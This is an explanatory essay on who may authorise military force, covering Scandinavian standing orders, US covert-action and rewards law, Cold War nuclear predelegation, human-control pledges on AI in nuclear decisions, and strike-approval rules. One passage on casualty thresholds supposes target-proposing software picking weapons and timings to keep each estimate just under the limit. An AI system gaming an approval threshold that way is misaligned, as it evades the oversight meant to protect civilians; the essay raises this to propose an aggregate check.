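Sweden's constitution lets the government authorise the armed forces to use force, within international law, to prevent violations of Swedish territory. The government did this in a 1982 ordinance, which sets out how the armed forces should detect and turn back foreign ships, submarines and aircraft, with weapons if necessary. A commander who finds a submerged foreign submarine in Swedish waters does not need to ask a minister before using force. The government can change how much freedom commanders have without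 a vote in parliament, because the rules are in an ordinance and not a statute.

Denmark and Norway went further after Germany invaded both countries on 9 April 1940, which left many units without clear orders. A Norwegian royal resolution of 1949, often called "the poster on the wall", directs officers to mobilise and resist an armed attack even when they have no contact with their superiors. The Danish royal order of 1952 requires forces to fight at once if an enemy attacks Danish territory or a Danish unit abroad, "without awaiting or seeking orders", even if their commanders know of no declaration of war.

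These orders are the strongest form of predelegation. They require action, so a commander who waits for the minister is disobeying them. They also remove an attacker's reason to cut the telephone lines or capture the cabinet, because the country still fights if its government can no longer give orders.

The order drew attention in January 2026, when President Trump was pressing for American control of Greenland, which belongs to the Danish realm. The Danish defence ministry told the newspaper Berlingske that the 1952 order was still in force. Its drafters had in mind an enemy whose arrival would clearly be an attack. If allied troops landed in Greenland and occupied an airfield without firing, a junior Danish officer would have to decide whether that was an "attack", and the decision could start a war inside NATO. The Danish constitution requires parliament's consent before the government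 uses force against a foreign state, except to defend against armed attack, so whether the government needs that consent also depends on what counts as an attack.

### Findings and rewards in American law

In the United States, only the president may authorize covert action, which is activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, the president must determine in a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write a finding, someone must record the decision as it is made, and the written finding must follow as soon as possible and "in no event more than 48 hours after the decision is made".

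Urgency therefore relaxes only the paperwork requirements, and the president must still decide before an agency acts. The law forbids a finding that authorises something already done, so an agency cannot act first and get the president's authorisation afterwards. But the statute excludes "traditional military activities" from its definition of covert action, so officials who classify an operation that way do not need a finding. For a secret raid, that classification may matter more than the rule that the president must decide first.

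The United States Code's *Department of Defense rewards program*, section 127b of title 10, shows how precisely a legislature can divide authority by rank. It allows payments to people who give information or nonlethal help against terrorism abroad or for the protection of forces. The Secretary of Defense may pay up to $5 million and can delegate that power to the deputy secretary and an under secretary, who may not pass it on. The Secretary can also delegate it to combatant commanders for rewards of up to $1 million, and they can delegate it further for rewards of up to $10,000.

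If an informant reveals a store of explosives, an officer with delegated authority can approve a reward of $8,000. A $600,000 reward needs the combatant commander's approval. A $3 million reward needs approval from the Pentagon, and the Secretary of Defense must also consult the Secretary of State because it exceeds $2 million. The amount is a good trigger for sending a decision to a higher level because everyone can see it in the request.

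The $10,000 limit does not apply when the combatant commander delegates to a deputy commander or, with Pentagon approval, to the head of a directly subordinate command. A program that checked only the amount would block a lawful $50,000 payment by the deputy. The program also needs a record of who holds which delegation, and those delegations are set out in letters and orders, not in the statute.

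Section 127d, in the same chapter of the United States Code, allows the Secretary to spend up to $20 million a year supporting foreign forces and others who help American special operations in irregular warfare. The Secretary needs the agreement of the ambassador or other head of the US mission, and the authority to make the money available "may not be delegated". Congress evidently thought officers could decide to pay an informant but not to back an armed group.

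### Whether Congress may write rules of engagement

Congress can decide who approves a $50,000 reward, but American lawyers disagree about whether it can decide who approves a strike. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". In *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations*, Mansour (2026) relies on that clause to argue that Congress may enact standing rules of engagement for operations abroad.

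The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the opposite view in a 2002 opinion on interrogation, arguing that Congress could not set the terms on which the president controls operations in wartime. The department later withdrew the opinion, but Mansour thinks its reasoning is still in use and that future presidents may repeat it, perhaps citing the speed of AI-driven weapons. A narrower version of the argument is more persuasive. William Howard Taft, a former president and later chief justice, wrote in 1916 that Congress could not order the army to fight a battle according to a certain plan, and few supporters of statutory rules would disagree.

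The dispute is therefore about where to draw the line between regulation and command. Daniel Maurer, a law professor whose work Mansour discusses, proposes a "military-agency test". Under this test, decisions that call for a commander's operational judgement presumptively belong to the president, while Congress may make rules that carry out duties under domestic or international law. Mansour draws a similar line based on the Constitution's original meaning and the level of war. In Mansour's account, Congress has its strongest claim at the strategic and operational levels, where it shares authority with the president, and its weakest at the tactical level.

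A reserved list doesn't fit neatly into either framework. A law forbidding attacks on civilians carries out a legal duty, so Congress may pass it under Maurer's test. A law requiring the Secretary's approval for any strike expected to kill more than ten civilians goes beyond what the law of war requires, and it also dictates how the president arranges the chain of command. It still looks more like a general rule than a battle plan, because it applies to every strike of that kind and doesn't dictate the choice of targets. A law that allowed only a committee of Congress to approve the strike would be much harder to defend.

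Little v. Barreme (1804) is an early precedent in Congress's favour. In 1799 Congress authorised the seizure of American ships sailing *to* French ports, and President Adams's administration instructed the navy to stop ships sailing *from* them as well. Captain George Little captured a ship coming from a French port, and the Supreme Court held him liable for damages because the president's instructions could not legalise a seizure that the statute had not authorised. The case concerned property at sea in a limited conflict, so it does not settle what Congress may require of an army in a major war.

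Even if Congress won the constitutional argument, a president might not obey the statute. Mansour accepts that presidents interpret their own powers and that judges are reluctant to intervene in national security, which leaves Congress with investigations, oversight and its control of funding. German courts annulled a minister's power before anyone had used it, but American courts might never rule on the merits of a statute on strikes.

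Such a statute would be harder for a president to discard quietly than a classified order, and the public could read it. It would also be slower to change. Congress amended the rewards law in ten separate acts between 2006 and 2016, one of which raised the combatant commanders' limit from $50,000 to $1 million. Annual revision is fast enough for payments to informants, but commanders in a campaign may need new rules within days. Congress could more sensibly use the statute to specify which office decides and how far it can delegate, and leave the numbers to orders that Congress can inspect. It faces the same choice in the 2026 bills on military AI.

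### The laws compared

| Country and action | Deciding office | Delegation | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: starting a war | Cabinet | To a committee of ministers | None; the government informs the Knesset as soon as possible |
| Germany: armed deployment abroad | Bundestag, at the government's request | In urgent danger the government may act first | Seven days for objections to a small deployment |
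| Germany: shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board | No office, in peacetime | None | None |
| Germany: domestic deployment in a disaster threatening several Länder | Federal cabinet as a body | None, even in an emergency | None |
| Germany: force against a drone threatening a disaster in one Land | Defence ministry, at the Land's request | Within the ministry and down the military chain | None |
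| Japan: destroying an incoming missile | Defence minister, with the prime minister's approval | Units may act on an order given in advance under approved procedures | The minister sets the period of the advance order |
| Australia: calling out the forces at home | Governor-general, on three ministers' advice | The prime minister alone may make an expedited order | 20 days for an ordinary order; five for an expedited one |
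| Sweden: force against intruders | Government, through a standing ordinance | To the armed forces | None |
| Denmark and Norway: resisting an armed attack | Commanders of the forces attacked | Already given to them by standing order | Immediate action |
| United States: covert action | President | None | Written finding within 48 hours if urgent |
| United States: rewards for information | Secretary of Defense, up to $5 million | $1 million to combatant commanders; $10,000 below them, with exceptions | None |
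| United States: funds for irregular warfare partners | Secretary of Defense, with the head of mission's agreement | None | None; $20 million a year |

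## Nuclear release orders and what the declassified record shows

American presidents have reserved nuclear use for themselves through their own orders and policy papers, not through a statute like the one on covert action. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, President Harry Truman's defence chiefs asked for control of the atomic bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held. Truman refused, saying that a weapon that wiped out women, children and unarmed people was not like rifles and cannon. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, credits Truman with the system of presidential control that the United States still has. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, kept that system but secretly allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking first.

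### How Eisenhower gave approval in advance

The exception began as one sentence in NSC 5602/1, the March 1956 statement of basic national security policy. Paragraph 11 says that forces will use nuclear weapons "as authorized by the President". The President and the Bomb, an online collection of documents, shows that Eisenhower approved the paragraph after seeing a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and only with a new last sentence: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." The paragraph therefore reserves the decision to the President but also permits predelegation.

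Eisenhower first authorised the use of nuclear weapons for air defence, in April 1956, against attacks over US territory and the coastal air defence zones. On 22 May 1957 he gave a much broader authorisation. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, explained the next year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that it added defence against attack from the sea, defence of US forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese attack, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The authorisation was to take effect only when the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. That took until late 1959.

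Questions about allies caused part of the delay. At a meeting in June 1958, the State and Defense departments disagreed over whether commanders abroad would have to respect agreements with the host country. Eisenhower decided that they would. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would then restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them.

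The other difficulty was defining what would trigger a nuclear response. The draft that Lay reviewed defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the country or to major US forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a big American port underwater. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked what would happen if it came from a Middle Eastern country. The draft allowed nuclear strikes on all elements of an attacking force, including those on Soviet or Chinese soil. Lay warned that with long-range weapons, defending a fleet could become equivalent to retaliation.

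### Who could act, and on what conditions

Eisenhower kept revising the instructions until May 1960. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command among the authorised commanders. The National Security Archive (2001), the research institute that obtained the documents, reports that the Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if the president and the president's successors could not be reached.

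The commanders could act only when there was clearly no time for a presidential decision, and the authority lapsed as soon as they could reach the president or a successor. Minor incidents did not count. An attack on US forces overseas had to target major forces, with the evident intention of making them militarily ineffective, but it did not have to be nuclear. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this but accepted it. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

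The orders to individual commanders covered what they could do if they lost contact with Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* requires a presidential order for retaliation unless communications have become impossible, and it warns commanders not to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to use every available means to find out whether an attack has happened. It permits the commander to assume that the United States has been attacked once the commander has established that communications are impossible.

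In that passage, silence from Washington counts as evidence of an attack. Eisenhower wanted a stricter test. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) quotes his insistence that a commander must have known "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred. The difference matters because a technical failure can also cut off Washington. The Atlantic order did include one safeguard, a requirement to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. The released copy may be a draft or a superseded version, and text that is still secret could change the meaning of the passage.

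Censors removed most of the procedures, three full pages and the limits on retaliation from the Strategic Air Command's order. In the Atlantic order, they left only the start of a sentence on what the commander may *not* use the weapons for. The master instructions, released in 2001, filled many of these gaps but not all. The Defense Department's representative apparently objected to full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect.

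### Delegation further down in the Pacific

At a meeting in December 1958, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower was concerned that lower commanders, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, should not receive nuclear release authority without specific presidential approval. The 1957 authorisation was looser, allowing delegation "where necessary and appropriate" to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower.

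Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked as a researcher for Admiral Harry Felt, commander in chief in the Pacific. In an interview republished by Naked Capitalism (2017), Ellsberg said that by 1961 Felt had delegated nuclear release authority to the Seventh Fleet and to various commanders, who had delegated it further. According to GPAX's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, a summary of Ellsberg's book, communications between the Pacific and Washington failed daily. If so, a condition written for the destruction of Washington was also met on ordinary days when the radio link failed.

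The 1957 text allowed delegation no lower than the level of the Seventh Fleet, although Eisenhower would have wanted to approve that step himself. Some of the officers Ellsberg met were far below that level. At a 1977 news conference, reported in Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had 12 aircraft in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major believed he could send them against targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg's testimony is the public evidence for Felt's delegation, and no released order confirms it. The major's belief doesn't prove that anyone had granted him the authority, but an officer who wrongly believes he may launch is just as dangerous as one who has permission.

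### Kennedy, Johnson and the four emergencies

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's staff secretary showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations. That month McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In January 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that only the president should decide to launch, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in 1964 McNamara recommended updated instructions, much the same as Eisenhower's, and President Lyndon Johnson approved them that March.

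Bundy's September 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (National Security Archive), describes four emergencies.

| Emergency | When a commander could act alone | Permitted target |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | If the delay in contacting the president would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
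| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | The same | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US | After every effort to contact the president | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | After every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or over the high seas. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when only military forces would be hit. The limit in the last row also removed the danger Lay had pointed out in 1958. The 1964 version works fairly well as an entry in a reserved list, because both the duty to ask and the permitted response depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

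The instructions for a president's death or absence were much cruder. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes orders for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked the United States, and even if that attack was conventional or accidental. Notes of an October 1968 White House meeting (National Security Archive, 1968) record a proposal to allow a response against either country alone. Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response.

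### A public reservation with a secret exception

Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, raised predelegation during the 1964 presidential campaign. Johnson replied in *Remarks in Seattle on the Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1964) that control rested solely with the president "in all foreseeable circumstances", although he had approved the updated instructions less than six months earlier. On 22 September, Bundy advised him to say something about predelegation in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

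Voters would have taken Johnson's speech to mean that no officer could fire a nuclear weapon without hearing from the president first, which was false. Johnson could have defended the speech on the technicality that a decision delegated in advance is still the president's, a reading that NSC 5602/1 supports.

Ellsberg publicly contradicted the official account in 1977, and the historian David Rosenberg referred to the instructions in print in 1983. The government released the first documents, heavily censored, in 1998 and the master instructions in 2001, eight years after the National Security Archive asked for them. Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst, found signs that predelegation continued at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 a White House official refused to comment, while other sources told reporters that some elements of predelegation still existed, according to the Los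 Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The public record does not settle whether any remain.

A statement that only a president may order nuclear use specifies who holds the authority but not whether the president has already delegated part of it. To rule out such delegation, a government would have to state that it has issued no advance instructions, and outsiders would still have to trust that statement.

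### Who may order use today

The seven governments in the table vary in how much they have said about who decides on nuclear release. The last column lists researchers' inferences, former officials' accounts and questions that public documents leave open.

| Country | What the government has stated | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president decides; neither Congress nor the defense secretary has to agree | Whether any predelegation remains |
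| United Kingdom | Only the prime minister can authorise use | Who the prime minister's nuclear deputies are, and what the letters of last resort contain |
| France | The president gives the order, and the chief of the defence staff has it carried out | What instructions exist if the president is killed |
| Russia | The president decides, under the published nuclear doctrine | Whether the defence minister or the chief of the general staff must confirm the order |
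| China | The Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces | Whether Xi Jinping, as its chairman, can decide alone or needs other party leaders |
| India | Only the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise use | Who belongs to the alternate chains of command for retaliation |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, controls nuclear policy and use | How far the army makes the decision in practice |

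India is unusual in having announced that it has alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes. When it set out its nuclear doctrine in January 2003, the government said the cabinet's security committee had approved these arrangements "in all eventualities", but did not name anyone in them.

Britain has the best-known fallback for when no leader is able to give the order. A new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each ballistic missile submarine, and the crews keep them sealed in a safe on board. A commander opens the letter only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British government and neither the prime minister nor a chosen deputy can be reached. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. According to historians and former officials, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving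 the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

A letter of last resort thus sets out what a submarine commander should do if communication from the government stops. The orders can change with each prime minister, and almost nobody else knows them. They may call for restraint, so the letters do not show that Britain has predelegated a strike. The commander must also judge whether the government still exists, reportedly in part by checking whether the BBC's Radio 4 is still on the air, which raises the same problem as the Atlantic order of 1959. British submarines have no permissive action link, so no coded lock prevents the crew from launching against the letter's orders.

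Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership, and Russian officers have said that it still exists. In most accounts, sensors check for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders, and a crew in a protected bunker decides whether to launch. Accounts differ on whether the system can work without that crew.

### Promises to keep AI out of the decision

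All seven states have also promised or endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds a "broad but loose consensus", with no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply it. The wordings differ in how much of the process they cover.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment in a 2022 working paper, which promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" should include much of the work done before a leader chooses. The US report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions but omits "all actions critical to", so one person somewhere in the process might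 satisfy it.

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary echoed the point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI that May, but those talks are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions.

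Congress added its own policy a month later, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. The text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, states that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards and lists three: the working of the weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section is a statement of policy that sets no penalty for a breach and puts no office in charge of checking compliance. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy still allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

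In its report to the 2026 conference, Russia says, according to an unofficial machine translation, that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in nuclear weapons matters, with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. That wording still allows software a large role. In 2024 Russia opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but "a decisive role" is no clearer.

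### What Trump and Xi wrote down in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on the military use of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. Under the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and SI should not be autonomous for major military actions. Under the second, no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

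The first half of the first version covers every military decision, while the second version covers only the start of major operations. Neither version defines "major", and a person can be involved in a decision without making it. Bessent's account supplies only two of the six parts of a usable list entry, the action and the trigger, and both are vague.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general remark by Xi, who told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither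 side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia did issue a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. The points listed in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* do not include AI. After an earlier summit in Washington that September, the American and Chinese governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The 2024 sentence therefore remains the clearest text that both governments have published on AI and nuclear use.

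### What "the decision to use" leaves open

A leader's decision comes late in a long process. Planners choose targets and prepare attack options, often years ahead. In a crisis, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and analysts or software judge whether it is real and who launched it. Advisers then present the options, the leader picks one, and the command system authenticates the order and sends it to the crews. A promise of human control over "the decision to use" clearly covers only the leader's choice.

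Suppose a warning program reports 200 incoming missiles, a planning program lists three large strikes in response, and the president, with a few minutes to decide, picks the smallest. A person has made the decision, as the Biden–Xi text requires. But the president's approval did little to prevent a catastrophe if the warning was false or the planning program left out the option of waiting for data from a second sensor.

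American presidents had a similar problem with options written by people. Burr describes how military planners in Nebraska prepared the nuclear war plan with little civilian scrutiny. Presidents Carter and Reagan asked for limited strike options and for options that spared cities, but the planners worked without reference to that guidance, and Pentagon civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s. Throughout those years the president had the authority to decide, but the officers determined which options he could choose from. Software that selects targets or ranks options could have the same influence and would be harder to question.

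Another gap is that the Biden–Xi sentence does not specify when the human has to decide, which could allow predelegation to a machine. A leader could sign an order in peacetime for a system to launch if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. The leader could then claim that a human had made the decision to use the weapons, much as Johnson could have claimed to control them in 1964. Section 1638 arguably rules this out, because it calls for positive human actions when the decision is carried out.

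## Executive directives and rules of engagement

Most of the reserved lists that shape soldiers' daily work are directives that a president, minister or alliance council issues without a parliamentary vote. These directives are far more detailed than constitutions and statutes, and the office that issued one can usually replace it within days.

### The numbered measures in the US standing rules

The US standing rules of engagement number measures according to who can approve them. In the redacted copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released, measures 001 to 099 need the approval of the Secretary of Defense. Combatant commanders can approve measures 100 to 199, though the Secretary may withhold that authority. Lower commanders can use higher-numbered measures unless a superior has forbidden it. Commanders don't need any of these measures to defend their units.

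Censors blacked out most of the reserved measures, but other parts of the rules show several decisions that only the Secretary may make. They include stopping ships in a maritime interception operation, sending troops with foreign police on drug raids, and protecting citizens of third countries during an evacuation. The Secretary must also approve any use of e-mail or web pages for psychological operations, which try to influence foreign audiences. That entry made more sense in 2005 than it does now, because entries tied to a technology become outdated quickly.

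A commander who needs a reserved measure requests it in writing. During mission planning, the operations staff and a military lawyer compare each option with the rules in force and look for measures that a higher headquarters normally reserves. They then send a numbered message that names the measure and explains why the mission needs it. If the Secretary has to decide, the combatant commander sends the request through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The reply has its own serial number and cites the request, which helps units track the current rules.

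The rules include a sample request in which a fictional task force, troubled by crime in its area, asks its combatant commander to approve measure 110, which permits the use of riot-control agents such as cayenne pepper spray to protect its people and buildings. The task force copies the message to 20 other offices, including the Secretary's. The sample sets no deadline for a reply. Because the measure is reserved, the troops may not use the spray without approval, even if no one replies.

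The same document has opposite defaults for operations abroad and at home. Overseas, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has reserved or restricted. Inside the United States, the companion rules on the use of force require the Secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic they do not list. A new kind of lawful weapon therefore needs prior approval by default only inside the United States.

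### How far self-defence stretches

Self-defence needs no approval, so the more broadly commanders interpret it, the more often they can use force without asking. Under the standing rules, an "imminent" threat need not be immediate, and officers at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent.

Corn (2016), a US Army lawyer, argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the rules of engagement have blurred the line between defending a unit and attacking an enemy, by applying much the same idea of self-defence to attacks on warships and raids on platoons. The paper traces the problem to the Cold War, when the rules were mainly guidance for naval forces. An attack on a warship can reasonably count as an attack on the country, but bandits who raid a platoon's food-distribution point are not attacking the United States as a nation.

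The war with Iran shows why that line matters for a reserved list. In May 2026, during a ceasefire, US officials said that commanders in the Persian Gulf could hit Iranian missile launchers that were moving or being loaded, without waiting for Iran to fire. According to The Yeshiva World's *Countdown to Conflict*, which relayed a Fox News report, officials stressed that resuming offensive operations was still President Trump's decision. But a strike on a launcher could itself have restarted the war. The commanders could also protect commercial shipping. Protecting foreign ships would have required approval from the president or the Secretary, so one of them had presumably given it in advance.

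Planned attacks may still go to senior leaders for approval, even when a government boasts of ignoring the rules. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States was fighting Iran without "stupid" rules of engagement. WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026) asked Mark Nevitt, a former Navy lawyer, who would have approved the torpedo attack that sank the Iranian frigate Dena that month. Nevitt, who no longer has a security clearance, thought the attack was probably planned and that approval would have involved Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

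### How a casualty threshold works

A casualty threshold turns a general concern about civilian deaths into a number that staff can check. The orders for a particular campaign usually set the number, which is normally secret. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes that planners expected to kill more than about 30 civilians went to Washington for approval.

Planners start with an aim point and a weapon, and work out where blast and fragments could hurt people. The US method has five levels. At the lower levels, planners check whether homes, schools or other civilian buildings are inside that area. If so, they look for a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack that would spare the buildings. They estimate casualties only if those changes aren't enough.

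Suppose a militia stores rockets in a warehouse next to a block of flats. The numbers here are invented. A large bomb would affect 600 square metres of the flats. Planners assume one person for every 25 square metres at night and expect half the people in the affected area to die, so they estimate 600 ÷ 25 × 0.5 = 12 deaths. If the local commander's limit is five, a higher office must approve the strike. A smaller bomb that affects 200 square metres lowers the estimate to four, and the local commander may approve the strike. By day, when planners assume one person for every 100 square metres, the estimate for even the large bomb is three.

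The limit determines who decides on the strike, not whether it is legal. Under the law of war, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Three deaths could be excessive if the warehouse holds a single rifle, and 12 might not be if it holds rockets about to be fired at a city.

Reporting the estimate as a single number also understates its uncertainty. The US method does not count pedestrians, people in passing cars, or deaths from secondary explosions, an obvious danger when the target is a store of rockets. An average can also hide a small chance of many deaths. A strike with a five percent chance of killing 60 people has an expected toll of three, so it stays below the limit.

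Another weakness is that the threshold applies to each strike separately. A commander with a limit of five expected deaths per strike could approve 20 strikes with four each, a total of 80, without asking anyone. Software that proposes targets quickly would make this easier, because it could search for weapons and times that keep every estimate just under the limit. A second threshold, based on total expected deaths over a day or a week, would detect this pattern.

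### Who approved American counterterrorism strikes

American presidents have rewritten the approval rules for strikes on suspected terrorists several times since 2013. The rules cover "direct action", which includes lethal strikes and capture raids. The table applies each version to one invented case, in which the Pentagon wants to kill a named foreign member of a terrorist group that the United States has already approved for attack. The person is in a country outside the recognised war zones, and US forces do not need to act in self-defence.

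| Rules | Who had to approve the strike |
|---|---|
| 2013 guidance | The Secretary of Defense, if the other senior officials all agreed and the president knew; otherwise the president |
| 2017 rules | Whoever the Pentagon's approved plan named, which could be a military commander |
| 2021 interim guidance | The White House |
| 2022 memorandum | The president, by approving the person as a target |
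| Since January 2025 | The 2017 rules again; in practice, senior officers |

The Obama White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) established a two-stage process. The president first approved an operational plan that set out the objectives, duration and weapons. An agency could then nominate a person who posed "a continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Lawyers, intelligence analysts and a committee of deputies reviewed the file. If the heads of the relevant departments were unanimous, the head of the nominating agency could approve the target, but only after receiving confirmation that the president had been told. The agency head could not delegate this power. If officials disagreed or the target was an American, the president decided.

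Even after a person was approved as a target, the agency could strike only with near certainty that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. This amounted to a non-combatant casualty threshold of zero. If a brief opportunity arose that did not fit the plan, the agency had to go back to the president.

President Trump's first administration replaced this system with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Under the new rules, each agency proposed "operating principles" that stated the approval level for each type of operation. The president still had to approve action against a new group and in some other cases, which are redacted. For the rest, a committee of deputies could accept the agency's proposal if nobody disagreed. The 2017 rules alone therefore do not show which officer may order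 a strike.

The 2017 text kept the standard of near certainty about non-combatants but let agencies propose exceptions. Middle East Eye reported that, in practice, the rules allowed a lower standard of "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. An agency could thus relax the casualty standard and lower the level of approval in the same proposal.

President Biden issued interim guidance when he took office on 20 January 2021. The guidance was meant to give the president "full visibility" of significant actions while officials reviewed the existing delegations, according to the White House's *Unclassified Annex*, a notice to Congress. The Defense Post reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said planned strikes outside Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq would need White House approval.

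The permanent replacement was the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which Biden approved in 2022. It required the president to approve each country's plan, each named target and every exception to the criteria, including strikes on people whose names were not on the approved list. If an emergency required action beyond those approvals, an agency head could ask for a faster review, but the president still decided.

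Once the president had approved a name, an agency could strike that person at any time until the next annual review, provided that it followed the country plan and met the targeting criteria. The president kept tight control over who could be a target but delegated the decision to strike in advance, so a commander with a suspect in view did not need further presidential approval.

The 2022 rules also had large gaps. They did not apply in "areas of active hostilities", which meant Iraq and Syria, according to Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action*. They left agencies free to defend American personnel and foreign partners under existing authorities.

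### The changes since 2025

Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). At a February meeting in Germany with US Africa Command leaders, Hegseth signed a directive loosening oversight of strikes and raids, CBS News reported in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. High-ranking officers could now strike officially designated terrorist targets without asking the White House, according to a defense official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025).

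The official said that the old approvals had been too slow for targets that might soon disappear. A National Security Council spokesman more bluntly blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). In terms of the earlier inequality, they were claiming that late approval was likely and that missed strikes had serious consequences. If true, this would be a good reason to delegate, but the officials gave no figures for how many targets had escaped while commanders waited.

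The president approved the campaign against suspected drug boats that began in September 2025, and an admiral approved at least one of the individual strikes. The White House report states that the president ordered the strikes. According to Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*, the president's press secretary said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to carry them out, and that Bradley had ordered a second strike on the first boat's survivors.

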